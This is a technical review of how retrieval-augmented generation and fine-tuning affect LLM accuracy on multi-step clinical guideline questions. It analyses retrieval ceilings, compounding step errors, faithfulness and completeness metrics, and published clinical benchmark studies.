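# Retrieval and fine-tuning for multi-step clinical guideline questions in large language models

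## How guideline questions are answered with retrieval and with fine-tuning

A clinical practice guideline is a published set of recommendations on what to do for patients who meet stated conditions. Doctors use guidelines to choose tests and treatments, and developers now use large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text one word-piece at a time, to answer questions about them. Developers can supply guideline content to a model in two ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages in a document store and adds them to the model's prompt before the model answers. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on guideline material, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its output) before it receives any questions. Many guideline questions need several steps of reasoning, and a model can fail at any of them. Whether retrieval alone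 corrects a failure depends on the step at which it occurs.

### Guidelines as conditional rules

The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) gives the standard definition of guidelines as recommendations intended to optimise patient care, based on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. The committee that wrote it also asked developers to consider important subgroups of patients, which largely explains why recommendations are conditional. A drug that helps most people with a disease may harm those with failing kidneys, so the guideline's writers add an exception.

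*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a recommendation from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) on catheter-directed treatment to dissolve a clot in the large veins of the pelvis and thigh. NICE recommends that doctors consider this treatment for people who meet all four of these conditions: symptoms for less than 14 days, good functional status, a life expectancy of a year or more, and a low risk of bleeding.

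Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) report that much of NICE's guidance has this "if–then" form. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, they used an LLM to translate pancreatic and lung cancer guidelines into logic rules. One rule amounts to "if the patient has obstructive jaundice, offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan". Some statements were hard to translate. One recommendation, that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain kind of scan, concerns no individual patient. Another, to offer a CT scan before draining the bile duct, depends on the order of two procedures, and the LLM consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate procedure. In *Using Clinical Guidelines, domain ontology, and LLMs for Personalized Leukemia Treatment Recommendations*, Xu, Dumontier and Sun point out that guidelines also mix prose with tables,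 flowcharts and references to other sections, and that converting all of it to plain text loses the decision logic in the flowcharts.

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat a recommendation as a function Y = f(X), where X is the list of the patient's clinical variables and Y is the prescribed action. The function f is a decision tree whose branching points are yes-or-no tests, such as whether the patient is at least 65. The tests that lead from a patient's facts to an action make up the decision path.

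An invented rule shows what following a path involves. Suppose the guideline for some disease contains this recommendation: give drug A, at 2 mg per kg of body weight a day, to patients who are 65 or older and have had symptoms for at least 14 days, but halve the dose if the patient's eGFR (an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood) is below 30. The patient, also invented, is a 71-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg, fell ill three weeks ago and has an eGFR of 26. A correct answer takes five steps:

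1. **Find the passage.** The model needs the rule, with its exception, either in the prompt or in its own memory.
2. **Extract the patient's facts.** She is 71, has had symptoms for 21 days, weighs 60 kg and has an eGFR of 26.
3. **Choose the branch.** Both conditions hold, and so does the exception, so she belongs on the half-dose branch.
4. **Compute any derived value.** Two times 60 is 120, and half of that is 60.
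5. **State the action.** Give drug A, 60 mg a day.

A model that finds the right passage and overlooks its last clause will recommend 120 mg, double the correct dose. Steps 3 and 4 can also change places. In lung cancer the stage of the disease is itself a derived value, worked out from the tumour, lymph node and metastasis findings, and the choice of branch depends on it. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, divide the work along nearly the same lines and count the execution of the guideline as a separate source of error, because a model can pick the wrong branch from correctly extracted facts. (They hand that part to a rule executor, meaning ordinary program code.)

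Many guideline questions need much less work than this. A lookup question asks for something that one passage states outright, so steps 2 to 4 involve almost no work. For example, one question in the test set of Lewis and colleagues is which factors put a newborn at increased risk of significant jaundice, and the answer is a list of four items in one section of one guideline. A multi-step question describes a patient, and no passage contains the answer, so the model has to work it out by applying the guideline's rule to that patient. One of the synthetic patients of Xu and colleagues is a 34-year-old man with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia whose genetic test shows a BCR::ABL1 fusion. The guideline sorts patients by whether they have the Philadelphia chromosome, which his record never mentions. The model has to know that the fusion is the sign of that chromosome before it can choose a pathway.

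Some questions fall between the two kinds. For example, deciding whether the clot treatment above suits a patient with a month of symptoms takes one passage and one comparison of numbers. *CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) instead grades questions about a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder as needing no reasoning, light reasoning or heavy reasoning.

### Conventional RAG

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG) comes from Patrick Lewis, Ethan Perez and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*,
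joined a pre-trained text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia and fine-tuned the combined system. Most guideline systems today don't fine-tune the generator. Conventional RAG searches once and then answers once. The NICE system built by Matthew Lewis and colleagues is a convenient example because they describe every stage.

The retrieval system uses 300 guidelines averaging 9,611 words, which were cut into chunks along their headings. Chunks over 600 tokens (word-pieces) were split at a natural break, with a 50-token overlap, and chunks under 200 tokens were merged with a neighbour. This gave 10,195 chunks. An embedding model then turned each chunk into a vector, a list of about two thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a user asks a question, the same model turns it into a vector. The system multiplies the question's vector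 with each chunk's vector, number by number, and adds up the products. A higher total means greater similarity. The system ranks the chunks by this score, blended with a keyword score, and puts the top ten (in general, the top *k*) into the prompt with the question. The prompt also includes instructions to use only the supplied text and to reply that no relevant guideline was found if the text does not help.

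The basic search put the right chunk among the top ten for 98.9% of 7,901 test questions. Adding a second model to re-score the leading candidates, a step beyond conventional RAG, raised this to 99.1% and raised the share of questions with the right chunk in first place from 69.9% to 81.0%. These results are excellent for lookup questions. An LLM had written each test question from a single chunk, with instructions to ask something that chunk addresses. Unlike questions that start from a patient's record, the test questions could therefore always be answered from one passage and tended to share its vocabulary.

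Two features of the search matter for rules with exceptions. First, similarity measures what a text is about, not whether a patient qualifies. In an illustration by Lewis and colleagues, the question about clot treatment after a month of symptoms scores 0.95 against the recommendation that limits the treatment to symptoms under 14 days. The search finds the right recommendation, but the model must still compare a month with 14 days. Second, chunking can separate a rule from its exception. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested this kind of loss on card agreements, which resemble guidelines in having conditions that refer to one another across sections. Models given eight retrieved chunks answered slightly less accurately than models given the whole agreement, mainly because the chunks left out conditions, exceptions or links between sections. If the search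 missed the chunk containing the invented rule's sentence about eGFR, even a model that reasoned flawlessly would answer 120 mg.

### Kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example inputs paired with the outputs it should give, adjusting the weights to make those outputs more probable. In *Medical LLMs*, for example, Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five small open models with one pass through 47,457 medical question–answer pairs, each put into a fixed template. What a model can learn depends heavily on what the pairs contain. If an answer gives only "60 mg a day", training rewards the right dose without showing how to reach it, whereas an answer that also writes out the facts, the guideline branch and the arithmetic trains the model on those steps directly.

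Changing every weight of a large model requires powerful hardware, so most groups with modest hardware train low-rank adapters instead. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each layer. If a layer's weights form a matrix W, the adapted layer uses W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With rank 16, which Pingua and colleagues used, B and A together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. LoRA reduces the hardware needed for fine-tuning but does not by itself determine what the model learns.

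Continued pretraining trains the model to predict each next word of raw text, such as the guidelines themselves, instead of using question–answer pairs. The model may learn to reproduce the sentence about drug A, but the text contains no example of applying that sentence to a 71-year-old woman.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, which requires a way to check them. To check answers, Shen and colleagues turned recommendations from 841 US guideline documents into 2,793 short programs, which return the correct action when run on a made-up patient. After a round of SFT on worked explanations, the model answered questions about such patients and received a reward of 1 for a matching action, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response in an invalid format. Training then made the better-scoring responses more probable. The reward covers only the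 final action, so a model that missed the kidney exception and misread the woman's weight as 30 kg would still reach the correct dose of 60 mg and receive a reward of 1. For this reason, Shen and colleagues grade the written reasoning separately when they test the finished model.

The methods therefore act on different steps. Conventional RAG changes step 1. It also spares the model from having to remember the thresholds and formulas used in steps 3 and 4, which can prevent errors there, but it does not change the model's ability to extract facts, compare them with a threshold or notice that an exception applies. Continued pretraining also acts on step 1, by replacing search with recall. What the model recalls stays fixed until someone trains it again, a drawback that Xu and colleagues contrast with RAG, which is easier to update. SFT on worked examples and reinforcement learning on checkable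 answers can change steps 2 to 5. Developers can combine these approaches, and Pingua and colleagues also used retrieval with their fine-tuned models.

### The ceiling on retrieval

A short identity separates what better search can fix from what it cannot. Let *r* be retrieval recall, the share of questions for which the search finds the needed passage. Then

P(correct) = *r* · P(correct | passage retrieved) + (1 − *r*) · P(correct | not retrieved).

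This is true of any system because every question falls into one group or the other. *RARE* (2026) lists three determinants of RAG accuracy, which correspond to the three quantities on the right: the quality of retrieval, the model's ability to use what it receives, and the knowledge already in its weights.

A hypothetical system might find the passage for 80% of questions, answer 70% of those correctly, and answer 30% of the rest correctly from memory. Its accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Perfect search (*r* = 1) would raise accuracy only to 0.70, because the other 30% of questions would still fail at steps 2 to 5. If the search stayed the same but the system answered 90% of questions correctly when it found the passage, accuracy would be 0.78.

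The effect of retrieval also depends on what the model can answer from memory. If the same model could answer 65% of the questions without retrieval, adding this search would lower its accuracy by three percentage points, because wrong passages can displace correct knowledge. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) draws that conclusion from a similar breakdown and proposes searching only when the model's confidence is low.

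von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, tested small open models on general-knowledge questions that each require two Wikipedia paragraphs. They counted retrieval as successful only if it found both, which keyword search did for 21.8% of questions. They also allowed for the model declining to answer. Qwen3.5 9B, with its reasoning mode off, correctly answered about 68% of questions when it had both paragraphs and about 23% when it did not. Weighting these rates by how often search succeeded and failed gives 0.218 × 0.68 + 0.782 × 0.23, or roughly the 32.6% they observed. More than half of the correct answers came from questions where the search had failed. Perfect search would raise this model's accuracy to about 68% if questions with hard-to-find paragraphs are no harder to answer once the model has those paragraphs, which may not be true.

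Researchers can measure the middle term directly by placing the correct source text in the prompt. In this condition, called oracle context, *r* equals 1 by construction, so any remaining error must come from a later step. Potluri and colleagues tested this condition with passages that clinicians had confirmed were correct, and errors persisted. The amount of remaining error varies greatly between tasks. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested models on 50 questions about a collection of 609 articles. When asked only for an answer, models given ten retrieved passages scored 22 to 44 percentage points lower than models given every source article. With 200 passages, the gap closed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and shrank to four points for GPT-5, so search was most of the problem in this test.

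Oracle context can also make a system look better than it is, because a real search returns the right passage along with several wrong ones. In combustion science, *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026) reports that the search found the source passage for 43.7% of questions, and that even on those the model scored 17 points below the theoretical ceiling. The study attributes this shortfall to the irrelevant passages retrieved with the right one. Fetching more passages to raise *r* may therefore lower the middle term.

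### How errors compound

The middle term covers several steps, and small error rates compound. If each of *N* steps fails independently with probability ε, and the answer is correct only when every step is, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − ε)^*N*, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out. If step 3 of the invented example is split into checking the conditions and checking the exception, there are six steps. At 95% accuracy per step, the model gets the whole answer right about 74% of the time (0.95^6). At 99% per step it would be about 94%, and at 90% about 53%.

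Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that getting one step right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses the general version, which multiplies the chance of success at each step *given that the earlier steps succeeded*, without assuming independence. Those conditional rates can be well above the rates for the same steps tested alone.

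*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the simple formula on software agents, using chains of up to 20 dependent tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the individual tasks. If success on each task were independent, it would complete about 35% of the 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap is an artefact, since the graders did not re-check every intermediate result. Part seems to be real, because a model that completes the start of a chain tends to complete the rest. The 74% for six guideline steps is therefore best taken as an illustration of how quickly accuracy can fall. Forecasting an actual model's accuracy would require rates measured on actual chains.

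Requiring every step to be right is also too strict. Misreading the invented patient's age as 77 instead of 71 doesn't change the answer, because both ages are on the same side of the threshold, but misreading her eGFR as 36 doubles her dose.

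## Guideline questions answered with and without retrieval

The most direct way to measure what retrieval adds is to ask the same model the same questions twice, once with guideline text in the prompt and once without. Several groups have run this comparison since 2024. The models usually did better with the text, often by a wide margin, and these results are the strongest evidence for retrieval. However, each comparison gives a single figure for the whole process, from search to answer. Whether that figure is relevant to multi-step reasoning depends on the questions and how the researchers graded the answers.

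### Gains in accuracy

In *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*, an early study that later ones still cite, Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on the European guideline for treating hepatitis C. They asked 20 questions five times each: ten about the guideline's main text, five about its tables and five patient scenarios. Two hepatologists wrote the questions and graded the answers without knowing which set-up had produced them. GPT-4 Turbo was right 43% of the time with no guideline and 67% of the time with the guideline's plain text in its prompt. Accuracy rose to 78% when the researchers removed clutter from the text and converted the tables to data files, to 90% when they gave the document a consistent structure and rewrote the tables as lists, and to 99% when they added instructions on how to read it.

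The paper calls this system RAG, but the system included the guideline in the prompt without splitting it into chunks, so there was no search that could miss a passage. Every stage used the same 20 questions, so the final format and instructions may suit those questions better than others. Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues (2025) later used fine-tuning for the same disease in *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*.

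In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) split two German guidelines, on narrowing of the carotid artery and on acute stroke, into 770 chunks and used a search to give each model the five that best matched the question. A neuroradiologist and a radiologist wrote 85 questions. The neuroradiologist and a neurologist graded the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong, without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested both with and without retrieval, went from 20.0% correct without it to 57.6% with it, and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 70.6% correct, Llama 3.1 405B 64.7% and Mixtral 8×22B 56.6%.

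Questions written from a guideline favour a model that has the guideline. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) instead used 449 multiple-choice questions that the American College of Cardiology publishes for doctors preparing for their specialist exam. They tested 14 models with and without retrieval from 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents. All 14 models scored higher with retrieval, nine of them by a statistically significant margin, though some of that gain may come from the textbooks.

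A benchmark on the German guideline for oral cavity carcinoma, a cancer of the mouth, shows why retrieval should be tested by comparing the same model with and without it. In late 2025, for *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked six systems 50 questions three times each. Three oral surgeons rated the 900 answers for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The one system with access to the guideline averaged 3.80, while four open-weight models without retrieval averaged between 2.54 and 2.86. But the system with the guideline ran on GPT-5, so this gap combines the effect of the guideline with the difference between GPT-5 and weaker models. The sixth system also ran on GPT-5, but with access to research literature instead of the guideline. It averaged 3.50, not significantly lower than the system with the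 guideline.

In July 2026 the group ran the experiment missing from the first round. Five models, including GPT-5, answered the 50 questions with and without the five best-matching guideline passages. Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer made none of the five models, graded each answer against a reference answer from the guideline. Retrieval raised accuracy by 0.64 points on average. The share of answers with a false or invented claim fell from 42% to 4%, with a steep drop for every model.

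The table gives accuracy for models that the three groups ran both ways. It includes five of the 14 cardiology models.

| Study and measure | Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vach and colleagues, % correct | GPT-4o-mini | 20.0 | 57.6 |
| Tarabanis and colleagues, % correct | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 57.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0 | 72.6 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6 | 86.0 |
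| | GPT-4o | 80.9 | 84.9 |
| | DeepSeek R1 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| Vollmer and colleagues, score from 1 to 5 | Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 |
| | Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 |
| | GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 |

Weaker models gained the most from retrieval. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in cardiology, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 in the cancer benchmark, the gain was too small to rule out chance. This pattern would fit if retrieval mainly supplies knowledge, since it would then help less when a model already has that knowledge. Scores near the top of a five-point scale also have little room to rise, as Vollmer and colleagues point out. Llama 3.1 8B's gain was large partly because it chose option A too often without retrieval and stopped doing so with retrieval. On another set of guideline questions, *RAG-X* (2026) reports that the same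 small model was more accurate with retrieval (71%) than with no text or with a long context.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model from December 2025, also gained little from guideline text. Széll, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, compared models with three anaesthetists on 34 questions about anaesthesia for orthopaedic surgery. They supplied the relevant guideline excerpts directly instead of searching for them. A judge model preferred GPT-4o's answer to the doctor's in 79.4% of comparisons without the excerpts and 91.2% with them. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 95.1% and 97.1%. These preferences are weaker evidence than accuracy would be. The doctors had no guideline available, and the judge was GPT-5.2 itself, which tended to favour whichever answer came second.

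Retrieval also needs a document store that contains the answer. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tested models on seven sets of open-ended biomedical questions, using passages from four collections. For Llama 3.1 8B, average word overlap with the reference answers was 22.5 without retrieval and between 21.8 and 22.9 with it. On questions from BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering dataset, overlap rose from 36.3 to 40.2 with BioASQ's own passages but fell with each of the other three collections. But word overlap is a crude measure. In the hepatitis C study, one such score rose only from 0.334 to 0.345, while accuracy graded by the hepatologists rose from 67% to 99%. A review, *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, found only one retrieval system among the studies it covered, and retrieval made that system easier to use but no more accurate.

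### Faithfulness for models that received no text

Lewis and colleagues tested the NICE system described earlier by putting 70 hand-picked questions to several models. They scored the answers for faithfulness, the degree to which the text given to a model supports the statements in its answer. O4-Mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, scored 0.995 with retrieval and 0.348 without. Meditron3-8B, a model with extra medical training, scored 0.43 without retrieval. Faithfulness does not measure accuracy, so these scores do not show that retrieval made O4-Mini's answers almost three times as accurate.

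The score comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*. A language model first breaks an answer into short statements. It then decides, for each statement, whether one can infer it from the context, meaning the retrieved text. The score is

F = |V| / |S|,

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the context supports. Lewis and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Mini as the judge.

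A model without retrieval has no context, so the definition of faithfulness does not apply to it. Lewis and colleagues omit their two measures of retrieval quality for these models but still report faithfulness, and they do not explain which text the judge checked the answers against. An empty context would support almost nothing, so scores of 0.348 and 0.43 suggest that the judge had some guideline text. If so, the score measures how closely an answer from memory matches passages the model never received. A true statement from another part of the guideline, or from general medical knowledge, would count as unsupported.

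The prompts probably widened the gap. With retrieval, the models had to keep to the supplied passages. Without it, they were told to reply that no relevant guideline was found if they had no guideline information, and that reply contains no clinical statement for the judge to find in the text.

To validate their faithfulness score, Es and colleagues needed pairs of answers in which one was less faithful than the other. They produced the less faithful answer by having ChatGPT answer questions about 50 Wikipedia pages without the source text. The pages all covered events more recent than ChatGPT's training data. The score agreed with human annotators on 95% of the pairs, so it is good at detecting answers written without the source text. O4-Mini's 0.647 difference is good evidence that the model used the passages when it had them, but the difference does not measure how many wrong answers retrieval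 corrected.

An answer can also be completely faithful to the retrieved text and still be wrong. If the search misses the kidney exception in the invented rule about drug A, the retrieved text supports the wrong answer of 120 mg a day. A model that had learned the exception in training and answered 60 mg would get a lower faithfulness score, because the retrieved text does not support halving the dose.

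Seven NHS clinicians found something similar when they graded two models' retrieval answers to the same 70 questions. GPT-4.1 was 98.7% accurate, and each clinician judged one of its answers unsafe on average. For O4-Mini the average was three, despite its faithfulness score of 0.995. Lewis and colleagues attribute the mismatch to missing information. The faithfulness score checks only the statements an answer contains, so it cannot detect omissions such as an overlooked exception. The clinicians did not grade any answers written without retrieval, so their results cannot show how much retrieval improved accuracy or safety.

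O4-Mini fell short of a perfect score only because of three flagged answers, and the judge was wrong about the worst of them. NICE's thyroid guideline lists two groups, adults with suspected pituitary disease and children, then gives a further test that applies to both. The judge took the test to apply only to children. A judge for multi-step questions would have to identify correctly which patients a condition covers.

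Vollmer and colleagues report a related measure, the share of citations that match the retrieved passages, which rose from 0% to between 51% and 89% with retrieval, depending on the model. They acknowledge that a model without passages cannot cite one "by construction", and they treat the rise as evidence that readers can check the answers, not as separate proof of better accuracy. Being able to check an answer is useful to a doctor, but because the starting value had to be zero, the size of the rise does not show how much the answers improved.

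### Whether graders knew which answers used the guideline

Expert grading measures correctness more directly, but the experts may recognise which answers used retrieval. To test this, Vollmer and colleagues stripped the citations from the answers in the paired experiment and asked the three surgeons to guess which ones had used the guideline. The surgeons guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so their ratings may partly reflect their expectations of retrieval. Their average rating for the original guideline system also rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second, a larger shift than the effect of retrieval.

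For this reason Vollmer and colleagues give more weight to the automated judge. It estimated a gain of 0.64, close to the surgeons' 0.61, but the researchers caution that the two may agree only because the judge has the same bias as the surgeons. The fall in false claims is better evidence because it rests on a yes-or-no check against the reference answer and established medical knowledge. Answers averaged 484 words without retrieval and 264 with it, and longer answers have more room for false claims, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

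Vach et al. and Kresevic et al. also hid the set-up from their graders but do not report checking whether this worked. Graders' expectations alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 20.0% to 57.6%, and the cardiology models improved when scored against an answer key that required no judgment from graders. The direction of the effect is therefore secure, but its exact size is less certain in the expert-graded studies.

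### How many steps the questions needed

Most of the questions appear to require little more than looking up a passage. Lewis and colleagues based each of their 70 questions on a single guideline and note that real questions often draw on several. Their search found all the relevant text for every question. In the oral cancer benchmark, 22 of the 50 questions ask for a fact, 17 ask for the strength of a recommendation or of the evidence behind it, and only 11 ask for a clinical decision or describe a patient. Vach and colleagues do not classify their 85 questions by the number of steps.

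Many of the cardiology questions may need several steps, since they cover diagnosis and treatment and were not written to match a passage, but Tarabanis and colleagues do not report how many do. A correct answer letter also does not show that the model followed the right decision path. Their prompt without retrieval asked for the letter before the explanation, so most models could not work through a case before answering.

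Retrieval seems to be nearly sufficient when a question is close to the guideline's wording. Vollmer and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with oracle context, meaning the correct section of the guideline for each question. It scored 4.96 out of 5, compared with 4.44 with ordinary retrieval, and made no false claims with the oracle context. Better search would probably close only part of that gap. Retrieval recall was 92%. If the search missed the passage for four of the 50 questions and all four answers got the lowest possible score, the average would drop by about 0.3, less than the actual drop of 0.5. Some answers probably lost points even though the search succeeded, perhaps because a chunk cut the section short or because the search also returned irrelevant passages.

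The group also wrote 25 questions directly from the guideline's recommendations. Retrieval raised accuracy by 1.11 points on these, compared with 0.64 on the original 50. On 20 questions from a second guideline, about a jaw disease linked to bone-protecting drugs, it raised accuracy by 1.07 points.

Retrieval may help less on harder questions. In the benchmark's first round, the system with the guideline led the four models that had nothing to consult by about 1.8 points on easy questions and 0.85 on hard ones. The lead shrank because the guideline system did worse on hard questions, while the four models scored about the same on both. The difficulty labels took into account how many guideline sections a complete answer needed, so they are a rough stand-in for the number of steps, but 11 of the 18 hard questions still asked for a fact or the strength of a recommendation. The systems in this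 round also ran on different models.

Only the hepatitis C study has results for the same model with and without the guideline on patient scenarios, and it includes just five scenarios. One describes a 55-year-old whose earlier treatment failed and gives the virus's genotype, several blood results and a measurement of liver stiffness. To choose a drug regimen, the model has to work out from the stiffness measurement whether the patient has cirrhosis. GPT-4 Turbo answered 20% of the scenario questions correctly without the guideline and 52% with the guideline's plain text in the prompt. On questions about the guideline's main text, its accuracy rose from 62% to 86%.

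Some of those failures came from tables garbled in the conversion to plain text, and accuracy on the scenarios reached 84% once Kresevic and colleagues had put the tables and text in order. Adding instructions alone then raised it to 100%, without any fine-tuning. The instructions corrected four answers out of 25 that the model had got wrong despite having the right text in readable form. However, five scenarios are too few to generalise from, and in one the question is only whether a patient should tell her hepatologist about a heart drug before starting treatment.

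In the study by Vach and colleagues, one team member reviewed the 50 wrong answers from the four models with retrieval and attributed 40 to the search, eight to reasoning and two to the wording of the question. In one of the reasoning errors, the model had the rule for hemicraniectomy, an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve pressure after a stroke, but misread the age threshold and chose the wrong branch. The group concludes that developers should concentrate on better search.

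Their count supports that advice for their own system, but it probably understates reasoning problems. It leaves out the 78 answers that the graders marked as inaccurate, a category that includes logical inconsistencies. It also treats all 40 cases in which the search failed as search errors, though the model might still have answered some of them wrongly with the right passage.

There is good evidence that retrieval alone corrects most failures on lookup questions, provided the search finds the passage and the text is readable. No comparable evidence exists for multi-step questions. The two studies that label their questions by type include 16 that call for a clinical decision or describe a patient, and only the five on hepatitis C have separate scores for the same model with and without the guideline. These comparisons also score only the final answer, not the steps behind it. To find the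 step at which an answer fails, researchers have to trace the evidence from the search to the recommendation, as a Yale-led group did with expert annotators.

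## Where retrieved evidence is lost

When a system with retrieval gives a wrong answer, the search may have missed the right passage, the model may not have used it, or the model may have used it and still left out something essential. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these failures in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They put 200 questions to GPT-4o and to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each with and without retrieval. Eighteen doctors and medical trainees then traced the evidence from the search results to the 800 answers, making about 80,500 judgements. A 2026 revision of the paper changes some of the figures and adds newer models.

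Half of the questions are short ones from patients using an online health service, such as one asking for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time. The other half are multiple-choice cases for doctors preparing for the US licensing exam, and they give a patient's history, symptoms and test results. Neither set tests a particular guideline, but the exam cases are closer to multi-step guideline questions because the model has to work from a patient's facts to an answer.

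### Must-have statements

To trace evidence, the annotators needed a list of what each correct answer should contain. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) already provided one for the patient questions. Doctors at K Health, the company that runs the online service, wrote answers to 201 questions. A second group of doctors split each answer into single facts, with GPT-4 suggesting the splits, and labelled each fact "must have" or "nice to have". To be medically accurate, an answer must include every must-have fact, while nice-to-have facts only add useful detail.

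One example concerns high blood pressure in patients with diabetes. The must-have statement is that treatment should include either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB (two classes of blood pressure drug), but not both. Statements about other drugs that a doctor may add to each are nice to have. If the doctors had listed the two classes as separate must-have statements, an answer that recommended taking both would have earned full marks.

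An answer's completeness is then

C = |M ∩ A| / |M|,

where M is the set of must-have statements and A is the set of statements that the answer supports. For instance, an answer that conveys six of eight must-have statements scores 0.75. Unlike the faithfulness score in the NICE study, completeness penalises omissions.

The exam cases came with expert explanations but no list of must-have statements. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to split the explanations into statements and select the essential ones, so the requirements for half of the questions came partly from one of the models under test. The two sets together have 1,925 must-have statements.

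Some must-have statements are conclusions about one patient, which no general text contains. For the invented rule about drug A, "give this woman 60 mg a day" would be a must-have statement, but the guideline passage gives only the conditions and the dose per kilogram. Although annotators could mark such a passage as partial support, these statements are still harder to match to a passage, so the search probably looks somewhat worse on exam cases than it was.

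### Losses from search to answer

For each question, the system retrieved 16 passages with MedCPT, an embedding model trained on searches of PubMed, the biomedical paper database. The annotators counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one must-have statement. Just under 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements according to the 2026 revision, and 32.8% according to the 2025 version.

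The search did worse on the exam cases than on patient questions. In the 2025 version, 15% of the passages retrieved for the cases were relevant, compared with 28% for patient questions, and coverage was 26% compared with 40%. Kim and colleagues attribute this gap to the detail in the cases, since a long history gives the search many things to match besides the subject of the question. The same problem could affect any system that uses a whole patient record as its search query.

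The overall figures, however, are weak evidence about a search restricted to guidelines. The document store held 23.9 million PubMed articles and 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, along with textbooks and other material. Only 723,000 passages, a little over 1% of the total, came from guidelines. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film, and Llama described the character. A store of guidelines alone would rule out that mistake. The guideline-only search of Lewis and colleagues had no such losses on their 70 questions, but those questions were also easier to match to a passage.

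The next losses came when the models chose which passages to cite. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages it received and Llama cited 28%. More than half of the retrieved passages each model cited were irrelevant. In the revision, the passages GPT-4o received covered 40.7% of the must-have statements, but the ones it cited covered 30.6%, and the passages Llama cited covered 22.1%.

The models also cited sources outside the retrieved passages, which the prompt allowed. These sources made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. Annotators could not find 77% of Llama's extra sources online, often because the title, authors or journal did not exist. Citations are an imperfect record of what a model used, because it can use a passage without citing it or cite one that did not affect the answer.

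The third stage was the answer. The table, from the 2025 version, shows what percentage of must-have statements the answers conveyed, grouped by what happened to the supporting evidence when the model had retrieval.

| Supporting evidence | Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | GPT-4o | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 56.9 |
| Retrieved but not cited | GPT-4o | 65.3 | 60.6 |
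| | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2 | 56.0 |
| Not retrieved | GPT-4o | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.3 | 44.8 |

Even with the evidence retrieved and cited, GPT-4o's answers omitted 28% of the must-have statements and Llama's omitted 43%. Multiplying the shares they included (72% and 57%) by the revision's figures for cited evidence gives a rough estimate that about 22% of must-have statements were retrieved, cited and included in GPT-4o's answers, and about 13% in Llama's. Most of the correct content in the answers therefore had no visible link to the retrieved text and probably came from the models' memory.

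The table also helps explain how retrieval can lower overall completeness while helping with some statements. By the revision's count, the search found nothing for 59% of must-have statements. Llama lost 6.5 points on these, which lowers its total by about 3.9 points, and gained 6.4 points on the 22% with cited evidence, which raises it by about 1.4. Averaged over the questions, completeness fell by 5.4 points for Llama and by 0.4 for GPT-4o.

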